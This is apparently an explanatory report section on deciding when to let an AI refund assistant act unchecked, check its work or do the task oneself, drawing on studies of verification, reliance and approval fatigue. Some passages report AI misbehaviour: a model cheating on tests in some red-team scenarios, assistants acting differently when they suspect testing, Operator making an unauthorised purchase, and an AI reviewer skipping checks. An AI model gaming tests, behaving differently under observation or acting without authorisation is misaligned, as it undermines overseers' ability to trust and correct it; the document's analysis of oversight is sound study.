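In METR's October 2026 review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would reveal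 a higher risk. Their fairly brief review used Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and no conclusions changed.

METR's reasoning about catastrophes also applies to a shop. Suppose the payment service rejects any refund larger than the original payment, and the assistant has never issued one. This record doesn't show that the assistant is careful with money, because a careless assistant would have the same record under that limit. The record therefore doesn't give the owner a good reason to remove the limit.

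The owner can still rely on the assistant and the limit together as long as the limit holds. The owner needs to reassess this arrangement when giving the assistant a new tool or a more capable model, because the old record can't show how the assistant will use options it didn't have before.

### Records that bear on the question

The most useful records come from tasks where the assistant could have taken a shortcut and somebody independently checked the outcome. Success on a task with no available shortcut doesn't show whether the assistant would have taken one. When the only evidence is the assistant's own report that it completed the task, a shortcut looks the same as honest work. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly makes falsifiability a condition for trusting AI agents that supply people with knowledge, alongside competence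 and good conduct.

For the shop, this shrinks the record from 200 refunds to the eight in which the parcel was late. If the warehouse's scans show that the assistant waited every time, the 95% upper bound on its rate of early ticks is about 31%. The bound would fall to about 5% if the assistant waited in all of 60 such cases. Collecting that many from real customers would take a long time, so the owner might test the assistant on some invented ones.

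The assistant may recognise invented requests as tests. The owner can make this less likely by copying the wording of real emails and using the same tools and instructions as in daily work. Real customers' late parcels are better evidence if the owner checks the scans only afterwards and nothing in the request or the tools indicates that anyone will check. A few dozen such cases could be better evidence than thousands of refunds for parcels that had already arrived.

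Even a perfect record with one kind of shortcut may not carry over to another. If the 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test were independent, they would put the upper bound on its cheating rate at about 3.5%. But that bound applies only to faulty tests of the kind Vaid used, and the same model sometimes cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios. An assistant that always waits for the parcel might still invent a reason for a refund when the form requires one, so the owner has to work out which shortcuts the job offers and look for cases of each.

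The owner should also examine refunds that the assistant delayed or refused. If a customer complained about the wait and the warehouse's scans show that the parcel hadn't arrived, the complaint is evidence in the assistant's favour. The assistant followed the policy even though paying would have been an easier way to satisfy the customer.

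## When to let it act, when to check and when to do the task oneself

For each kind of refund, the shop's owner can handle it personally, check the assistant's work before the money goes out, or let the assistant send it unchecked. The best option depends on how likely an error is, how much it would cost, and how much of the owner's time each option takes.

### Comparing the three options

Let L be the average cost of an error to the shop, with lost time and goodwill valued in money. If the assistant gets a refund wrong with probability q, an unchecked refund has an expected cost of qL. A check costs c and catches a share d of the errors, so a checked refund has an expected cost of c + (1 − d)qL. If the owner handles the refund personally and never makes mistakes, it costs m.

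Checking has a lower expected loss than not checking when c + (1 − d)qL < qL. Subtracting (1 − d)qL from both sides gives c < dqL, or q > c/(dL). A check is therefore worthwhile if it prevents more loss on average than it adds.

Suppose L is $200, a check takes $1 worth of time and catches 90% of errors, and handling a refund personally takes $5 worth of time. The owner should then check whenever q is above 1/180, or about 0.56%. With a uniform prior, the shop's record gives an average q of about 0.5% for ordinary refunds, 8% for unusual ones and 50% for partial refunds in yen, which the assistant has never handled.

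| Refund | q | L | Unchecked | Checked | Handled personally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5% | $200 | $1.00 | $1.10 | $5.00 |
| Unusual | 8% | $200 | $16.00 | $2.60 | $5.00 |
| Partial, in yen | 50% | $200 | $100.00 | $11.00 | $5.00 |
| Ordinary, very large order | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100.00 | $11.00 | $5.00 |

Letting ordinary refunds go out unchecked costs less than checking them, but only by 10 cents. The owner should check unusual refunds and personally handle partial refunds in yen. The 50% estimate of q for the yen refunds is probably too pessimistic, since it leaves out the assistant's success with other refunds, but q would have to be below 20% for checking them to be cheaper than handling them personally.

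If an error would cost $20,000, the owner should handle even ordinary refunds personally. The last two rows show the same costs because the choice depends only on the expected loss, qL, which is $100 in both. With these values of c, d and m, the assistant can act unchecked when the expected loss is below $1.11, and the owner should take over when it is above $40.

The advice about very large orders depends heavily on assuming that the owner makes no mistakes. An owner who gets one refund in 1,000 wrong has an expected cost of $25 on such an order, more than the $11 for checking the assistant's work. Working out the amount independently and then comparing it with the assistant's would be safer. This costs little more than $5, and a wrong payment would go out only if the owner and the assistant made the same mistake.

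*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses the same three options for employees who use AI. It finds that a tiny difference in how well someone spots errors can switch that person from one option to another. The shop's owner faces a similar jump: under the formula, the owner should check nothing at a q of 0.55% and everything at 0.56%. Both options cost the owner about the same at that point, but ten times as many errors reach customers when the owner doesn't check.

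### When the average isn't cautious enough

A margin of 10 cents is small compared with the uncertainty about q. If the owner had found one error among the 190 ordinary refunds, the average would be about 1%, and checking would save almost 90 cents per refund. Checking is also cheaper if q is 1.6%, the 95% upper bound for the ordinary refunds.

For a single refund, an owner who can afford the loss should use the average. The expected cost rises in proportion to q, so the average gives the right weight to the possibility that q is as high as 1.6%. This holds only if the prior is reasonable, and the uniform prior is chosen more for convenience than from considered belief. The bound is a better guide when the owner has little confidence in the prior, or when errors would stay hidden and the owner couldn't correct a bad decision later.

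Caution is also fairly cheap here, since a needless check wastes at most $1, while skipping checks costs an extra $8 per refund if q is really 5%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) finds a similar asymmetry in a model where people choose how long to check. When the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold for checking, someone who underestimates it tenfold loses nearly five times as much as someone who overestimates it tenfold.

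Lijo also uses the 3/n rule to calculate how many checks would justify stopping them. For the shop's ordinary refunds, the owner would need about 540 checked refunds without an error, and has 190. If q is 0.5%, checking the next 350 would cost only $35 more than leaving them unchecked.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a much more cautious rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". In the worst case, the assistant gets every refund wrong, and the expected cost per refund is $200 without a check, $21 with one and $5 if the owner handles it. An owner following this rule would handle every refund, whatever the assistant's record, so the rule can't help anyone decide when a record is good enough.

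Comparing averages isn't enough for some losses. If one $20,000 error would bankrupt a shop, years of small savings can't make up for it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore combines expected utility with a limit on the probability of a severe loss. It also treats permission as a separate requirement: an assistant that doesn't know whether it is authorised to act may ask, but it may not act, however useful the action would be. Under that rule, Operator could have asked Fowler whether he wanted the eggs but couldn't have bought them.

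### Why a check can cost more than the task

Checking is never the best option if it takes more effort than doing the task oneself. That is less likely with a refund than with a long report. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on professional tasks that took experts 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes. If the expert has to start again whenever the draft isn't good enough, trying the model first saves time only when more than 27% of its drafts are acceptable.

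GPT-4o's drafts beat the expert's work only 12.5% of the time, so on this calculation, using it made the expert about 15% slower. GPT-5's drafts won 39% of the time and made the expert 12% faster. Newer models produce better drafts, but Lijo calculates that even if every draft were perfect, the time spent reviewing them would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

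Reviews take so long because the reviewer hasn't worked out the reasoning by doing the task. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a reviewer has to reconstruct that reasoning, compare each step of the finished work with it, and decide which differences are harmless. Clicking "approve" is much quicker, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes about code, but it may catch almost nothing. Someone who understands nothing about an agent's output can still satisfy a rule that a human must approve it (Lumbroso, *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, 2026).

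Even a slow check can miss most errors. Huang and colleagues applied their model to data on one clinician who read 38 cases. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI help. The AI alone got them all right in 36.8%. According to their model, checking took up most of the clinician's time with the AI but caught only about 9% of its errors. One clinician's results don't show how well people check in general. But if the owner's checks caught only 9% of errors, they would never be worth $1, and the owner should leave refunds unchecked while q is below 2.5% and handle them personally above that.

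Lumbroso suggests making checks easier by having the assistant give, with every important decision, a condition under which it would have decided differently. For example, the assistant might write that it is refunding $30 instead of $40 because the lamp came back without its shade. The owner can then look in the parcel, and will find the shade there if the stated reason is false.

The owner could also have a second AI system check the work, but how thoroughly it checks may depend on what it has been told about the first. Lijo had a model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it looked up figures for every brief and no errors got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and 9 of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified helped little. An owner who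 uses an AI reviewer should probably not tell it about the assistant's excellent record.

Delay is another drawback of checking. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) discusses LookOut, an assistant that Eric Horvitz described in 1999. LookOut chose whether to act, do nothing or ask its user, but its design did not allow for a user who fails to answer in time. If the shop's owner checks refunds only on Fridays, c has to include the annoyance of customers who wait all week.

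These costs may matter more as assistants improve. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, which encourages people to use AI without checking its work and lets hidden risks build up.

### Undo, limits and previews

The owner can also reduce the harm from errors by making sure somebody can reverse them, but reversing an action is harder than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A refund fails the last two as soon as it arrives, because the customer has seen the money and has to agree to send it back.

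Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate changes made after the agent's edit. It is also hard to judge in advance what can be undone. They sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 67 of the 148 new ratings put the tool in a less reversible class than the original rating had.

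*Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if putting it right would be prohibitively expensive. By that standard, a $15 overpayment may be irreversible, since few shops would sue to recover it, but it is also harmless enough to ignore. An underpayment is reversible because the owner can pay the customer the rest, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment.

Suppose the payment service holds every refund for a day, during which the owner can cancel it for free. If the owner notices half of all errors in that time, L falls from $200 to $100 on average, and the threshold for checking doubles to 1.1%. The delay doesn't reduce the loss from errors that the owner notices after the refund has gone out.

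A spending limit caps the loss even if nobody notices the error. If the assistant may send refunds of up to $50 and has to pass larger ones to the owner, L falls to about $50 for the refunds it sends. The threshold rises to 2.2%, above the cautious bound of 1.6%, so the owner can leave ordinary refunds of this size unchecked. The owner also needs a daily limit, because the assistant could repeat the same $50 mistake all night. Neither limit helps a customer whose refund the assistant wrongly refuses.

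A preview, or dry run, shows what the assistant is about to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends previews along with an action log and an undo button. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, it recommends a follow-up message. A preview can make checks easier and more effective. Fowler would probably have stopped the purchase if Operator had shown him an order for $31.43.

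But a preview covers only the action it shows. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, then Oma edits a required field. The agent still has a record of a successful check, but of the earlier draft. Similarly, if the owner approves a $40 refund and the customer then changes the bank account, the approval shouldn't carry over. The payment service could enforce this by accepting only the amount and account that the owner approved.

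### Spot checks

If an owner stops checking ordinary refunds, the record stays at 190, and the owner may learn only from customers that an update has made the assistant worse. Checking a random tenth of refunds keeps the record growing. If q is 0.5%, each check costs $1 and prevents 90 cents of losses on average, so the net cost is about 1 cent per refund.

But spot checks can be slow to reveal a problem. If an update raised q to 5%, the owner would need about 220 refunds on average to catch the first error, and the errors that got through would have cost about $2,000 by then. It is better to check every refund for a while after any known change. At that error rate, 50 checks in a row would have a 90% chance of catching at least one error.

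The owner should check a random sample of refunds, because checking only the suspicious ones wouldn't show how often the others are wrong. The assistant also shouldn't be able to tell which refunds the owner will check, or the record may show only how it behaves when it expects to be checked.

Since the owner does fewer spot checks than routine checks, each spot check can be more thorough. A quick look may catch 90% of errors but miss every error of one kind, such as those caused by an outdated exchange rate. Recalculating a few refunds from scratch, which costs $5 per refund, could reveal errors that hundreds of quick checks would miss.

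### Whether higher stakes require more reliability

At the same q of 0.5%, the owner can leave a refund unchecked when an error would cost $200 but should handle it personally when an error would cost $20,000. Schmidt and Blatt would say that the larger potential loss raises the standard for reliability itself. On their view, a rate of true beliefs high enough for one use may be too low for another with higher moral stakes.

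Gao's *Varieties of Pragmatic Encroachment* describes pragmatic encroachment as the view that whether a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, depends partly on practical factors such as the consequences of being wrong. The usual example is someone who means to deposit a cheque on a Friday, sees a long queue and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, this person seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing it would be disastrous, they don't seem to know this until they have checked the opening hours, even though they start with the same evidence.

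Schmidt and Blatt conclude that higher stakes also call for more elaborate reasons for thinking that the rate is high enough. They acknowledge that purists reject this idea, known as pragmatic encroachment, and hold that the stakes change what you should do but not what you are justified in believing.

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make value judgements, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey replied that scientists should only assign probabilities. Suppose tests show that a batch of roller-skate bearings and a batch of polio vaccine are equally likely to be sound. We might use the bearings but reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine would do much more harm. We might even give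 the vaccine to monkeys but not to children, although the evidence is the same, so whether that evidence is enough depends on the decision being made.

Kim (2017), in *Pragmatic encroachment in epistemology*, reports another purist example. A surgeon who has studied a patient's chart may know that the left kidney has to come out and still be right to double-check just before operating. If so, needing to check doesn't show that the surgeon lacks knowledge. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* similarly accepts that stakes can affect how people inquire and form beliefs, but denies that they change the standards for evaluating those beliefs.

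The purist approach is more practical for the owner. The record supports the same estimate of q whether the customer bought a mug or a chandelier, and L accounts for the stakes. A verdict that the assistant is "reliable" would have to change with the price of the item. For the same reason, a developer's error rates for each kind of task are more useful to an owner than a promise of reliability.

Schmidt and Blatt are still right that high stakes call for better reasons. If the owner's estimate of q is off by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost of an unchecked refund is off by 20 cents when L is $200, but by $20 when L is $20,000. It is therefore worth spending more to estimate q accurately when L is larger.

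### When the owner disagrees with the assistant

Suppose the owner checks a refund and thinks the assistant got it wrong, but the assistant has a better record than the owner. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers preemptionism, the view that people should defer entirely to a system like this and let its output replace their own reasons. The argument for it is that if a source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement will only make you less accurate.

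Suppose the assistant decides 99% of refunds correctly and the owner 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the assistant is right about five times out of six, so an owner who always defers will be right more often than one who always insists. But the disagreement has raised the chance that the assistant is wrong from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6, which is far above the threshold for checking. The owner should therefore look at the case again before paying anyone, and defer only if there is no time for that.

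Lange rejects preemptionism, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasoning, for several reasons. An AI system may not have considered everything the user knows, but its success can make people assume that it has. People who rely on it for most of their information may not notice when it misleads them. If it gives no reasons, a doctor who defers to its verdict instead of reasoning for themselves is left with no understanding of the case.

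Lange proposes instead that people should treat the output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default but reconsider in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

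The last situation is common in a shop. If a customer phoned to say she was keeping the lampshade, and the assistant reads only emails, its 99% record is no reason to ignore the call.

Lange calls this weighing the total evidence, but the rule doesn't specify how much weight to give each reason. In practice the rule is closer to preemptionism with exceptions. A preemptionist could also object that people are too quick to think they know something the system doesn't. The owner can test this by recording each disagreement and who turned out to be right. If the owner was right in only 4 of 20 disagreements, deferring is usually the better policy. But if all four involved a phone call, the owner should keep overruling the assistant in such cases.

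Lange adds that experts who always defer may lose the skill they need to notice when the system fails. This is another reason for the owner to work out a few refunds from scratch.

### Losses that fall on other people

The calculation so far includes only the shop's losses, but a customer who is refunded too little also loses money. Suppose an error in an unusual refund costs the shop $10 and the customer $190. If q is 8%, an owner who counts only the $10 will not check these refunds, because checking is worthwhile to her only when q is above 11%. An owner who counts the full $200 will check them at that same q.

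People can delegate too much and check too little even when they judge the assistant correctly. Huang and colleagues show that this can be rational for employees who bear less of the loss than their employer does. Lijo likewise notes that the loss from an error that gets through often falls on someone other than the person who should have caught it.

Adding customers' losses to L corrects the calculation, but customers also didn't choose the risk. The owner decided to use the assistant and keeps the time it saves. Customers may benefit too, if their refunds arrive sooner, but quick refunds for others don't help the customer who gets the wrong amount. For serious harms, such as sending one customer's address to another, it makes more sense to limit the probability of the harm than to use a total in which enough small savings could outweigh it. Waghmare and Sufi point out that deleting the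 message doesn't undo a disclosure like this.

The risk may also differ between customers. Schmidt and Blatt say that people assessing a system should look at its error rates for particular social groups as well as overall. Suppose one customer in 20 writes in a second language, and the assistant gets 5% of these customers' refunds wrong but about 0.26% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, so the owner would leave all ordinary refunds unchecked, even though the assistant is about 19 times as likely to get a second-language customer's refund wrong.

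Checking only their refunds would protect them but make them wait longer. It might be better to give all customers a form with separate fields for the order number and the item, so that less depends on how they write. Customers also need an easy way to reach a person who can correct a mistake. That would reduce their losses and let the owner learn of errors that would otherwise go unrecorded.

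## How people adjust their reliance, and what helps them

The rule for checking works only if the owner estimates the probability of failure roughly correctly and the fiftieth refund is checked as carefully as the first. Experiments with people who work alongside algorithms suggest that neither is safe to assume.

Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. John Lee and Katrina See popularized the phrase in a 2004 paper on trust in automation. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) credit them with the field's most commonly accepted definition of trust, which is a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals. Trust in this sense doesn't require goodwill or commitment, so it is close to the expectation of success that reliance depends on.

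### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In a typical experiment, participants answer a question, see an AI system's answer and then give a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two scores for this design in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. Relative AI reliance is how often people give the right final answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they give the right final answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

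Suppose the owner works out some refunds before looking at the assistant's amounts. In 40 cases the owner was wrong and the assistant was right, and the owner switched to the assistant's amount in 32 of them, so relative AI reliance is 80%. In 10 cases the owner was right and the assistant was wrong, and the owner kept the right amount in 4 of them, so relative self-reliance is 40%. An owner who always switched would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Cases where both arrive at the same amount don't count, because they don't show whom the owner followed.

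Researchers classify the same behaviour differently. If someone starts out wrong and switches to correct advice, one scheme counts this as appropriate reliance and another as "beneficial over-reliance". According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), there is still little research on which measures are valid across fields.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a more basic objection to the usual definition of reliance, which they think mixes up two problems. People may have a wrong idea of how accurate the AI is, or they may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Guo and colleagues think this confusion explains why studies seem to contradict each other. Many find that people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too rarely. Yet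 when researchers look at individual answers, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too often.

They therefore define a person's reliance level as the chance that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. For example, suppose the owner and the assistant disagree about 100 refunds, and one of them is right each time. In 50 cases, the customer phoned the shop with details the assistant never saw, and the assistant is right in only 15. In the other 50, it is right in 45.

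| How the owner decides | Reliance level | Correct refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows the assistant | 0% | 40 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50 |
| Always follows the assistant | 100% | 60 |
| Follows it unless the customer phoned | 50% | 80 |

The owner who tosses a coin follows the assistant exactly as often as they should, but does worse than the owner who always follows it. The coin-tossing owner loses 30 correct refunds by following the assistant in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. The owner who always follows the assistant loses 20 correct refunds through reliance loss, which comes from following it too often or too rarely.

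The two losses need different remedies. An owner who misjudges the assistant's error rate needs better figures. But an owner who can't tell which of its refunds are wrong would gain little from knowing that it is right in 60% of disagreements, and more from a list of customers who phoned.

These measures require people to commit to their own answer first. An owner who did that for every refund would save no time with an assistant. But the owner could calculate the scores from the few refunds they work out from scratch as spot checks.

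### Learning from mistakes and stated accuracy

The best-known experiments on how people learn from an algorithm's record are more than ten years old and used simple statistical models. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how real students had ranked in their class, as a percentile, from details such as test scores and work experience. Before they started, some participants saw a statistical model's results on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither.

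Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide their bonus for the next 10 students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't.

The effect appeared again when 1,446 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. It also appeared when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so pride in their own judgement doesn't fully explain it.

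Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the model did better for 610 of them. In three of the four studies that allow the comparison, even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its forecasts. In the fourth, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. Dietvorst and colleagues had told them that thoughtful analysts built it, but its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. The participants' own forecasts were worse, off by about 27 percentiles, yet seeing those errors did not consistently reduce their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human.

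People sometimes trust predictions more when they think an algorithm, rather than an expert, made them, according to a study by Logg and colleagues cited in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The paper also cites a later finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts slightly.

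One mistake in 200 refunds may be a reason for the owner to check the refund assistant more often. It is a reason to stop using the assistant only if the alternative is better, and an owner who has never counted their own mistakes doesn't know whether it is.

Owners usually have both the developer's accuracy figure and their own experience with the assistant. Yin and colleagues tested how people combine the two. They had 1,994 people predict whether participants in a speed dating event wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, people saw a model's answer and could change theirs. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy, and told each of the others that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

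Before they saw this result, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, although its answers were the same for everyone. Afterwards, stated accuracy explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. A bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference to how much people followed the model.

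How much people should have changed their minds depends on how surprising the result was. A model that is 90% accurate would score 16 or lower on 20 cases about 13% of the time, so a score of 16 is weak evidence against the stated figure. If the new cases resembled the old ones, people should have kept giving the stated figure considerable weight.

In another experiment, the model got only 11 of the first 20 cases right. After that, people followed it about equally often whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. This was sensible, because a model that was 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20. The 90% figure must have been wrong or have come from a different kind of case.

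In a third experiment, the model's observed accuracy affected how much people followed it, whatever its stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues also looked at how individuals changed between the two halves of the first two experiments. The changes fit the idea that people compare the model's results with their own and follow it more if it did better, except when it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Dietvorst's participants failed to make roughly this comparison, possibly because they saw the errors one at a time, while Yin's participants saw both scores on one screen.

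More recent work has tracked how reliance changes from case to case. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 patients each with the help of a simulated AI. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it. After each case, the doctors saw the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The simulation determined whether each diagnosis was right independently of earlier ones, so a good run was evidence about the AI's general accuracy but gave the doctors no extra reason to believe the next diagnosis. Some of the difference may be between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than between good and bad runs, but neither a doctor's disposition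 nor the AI's recent run helped them recognise a wrong diagnosis.

### Guessing what else it can do

An owner who has seen the assistant handle one kind of refund also has to guess how well it will handle others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and moral philosophy.

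For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour had little effect on what people expected of the model in chemistry, but a wrong answer made them more doubtful. This is a sensible way to judge a person, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one.

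Language models don't fit this pattern so well. Llama-2, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, correctly answered a question about the economics of saving but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out which position a football player would end up in after some swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

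This can make a more capable assistant do worse in practice. Suppose a shop gets requests for 90 full refunds in dollars, 5 full refunds in yen and 5 partial refunds. Assistant A can handle only full refunds in dollars, and the owner gives it nothing else, so it makes no mistakes. Assistant B can also handle full refunds in yen. The owner sees this, assumes that it can handle partial refunds too, and gives it all 100 requests. B gets 95 right but sends out 5 wrong refunds.

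Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their results matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but worst when a user would rely on the model only if at least 99% confident. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence. The evidence for this is thin, because scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the expectations at this stage came from a program trained to predict people's guesses.

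These models are long out of date, but the mismatch remains. In experiments reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), people expected the same things to be difficult for a language model as for humans. The results of Kelly and colleagues' exam contradict that expectation even for current models. Someone who judges an assistant by what humans find difficult may therefore check its answers least on the tasks where it is weakest.

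### Approval in everyday use

In these experiments, people mostly decided whether to accept an answer. With an assistant that acts, they also have to decide whether to approve each step, interrupt the assistant or let it continue. Experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code more often let it run without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's study defined a turn as the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

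Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons people gave for interrupting lend this interpretation some support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

But people who interrupt more often don't necessarily interrupt at the right moments. The study didn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes people caught and how many they missed, so we can't tell judgement from habit. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that some people may have changed a default setting they disliked. People who had bad experiences presumably stopped using the product long before their 750th session, so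 the most experienced users are partly the people it suited best.

People seem to supervise agents less closely on harder tasks. In the company's data on other customers' agents, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which may make up for some of the missing supervision if it asks at the right times.

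*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides better evidence on habit. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action. Nearly all of those actions may have been safe, so the approval rate doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do some coding and, partway through, put a clearly dangerous command in one of the permission requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

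The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. People might also be more careful with their own code than the testers were in a test environment. But that can't easily explain the decline, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk at the beginning either.

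If the shop owner plants wrong refunds to test the checks, some of them should therefore come late in the session. Ten refunds checked each morning may also get more attention than fifty on a Friday afternoon.

Users reacted quite differently to plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code showed them. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, or perhaps a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command to list the files in a folder, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted.

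### Approving a plan first

If people pay more attention to plans, having them approve one before the assistant acts might help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on a language model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people could take part in the planning, the execution or both.

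Taking part helped people correct imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, so the agent could do better. But it also tired them and made them less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse.

It also didn't help people judge whether the agent had succeeded. He and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong plans misled people into trusting the agent. A refund assistant's plan might be to look up the order, compare the request with the policy, pay the customer and send an email. The owner would probably approve this plan, and it would read the same if the assistant then paid twice the right amount. The owner can tell from the plan if the assistant has misunderstood the task, but has to check the payment to find a wrong amount.

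### Explanations and confidence

Explanations have been a disappointing way to help people spot errors in AI advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions when AI advice came with an explanation and when it didn't.

Opposing effects may cancel out in this average. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to correct advice when the explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples were also less likely than people who got no explanation to keep their own correct answer when the advice was wrong. The estimates are imprecise (the fall in relative self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to 25%), but they suggest that examples made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was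 right.

A newer experiment shows that explanations can seem to improve people's judgement when they only make the advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people were no better at telling right advice from wrong. They overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

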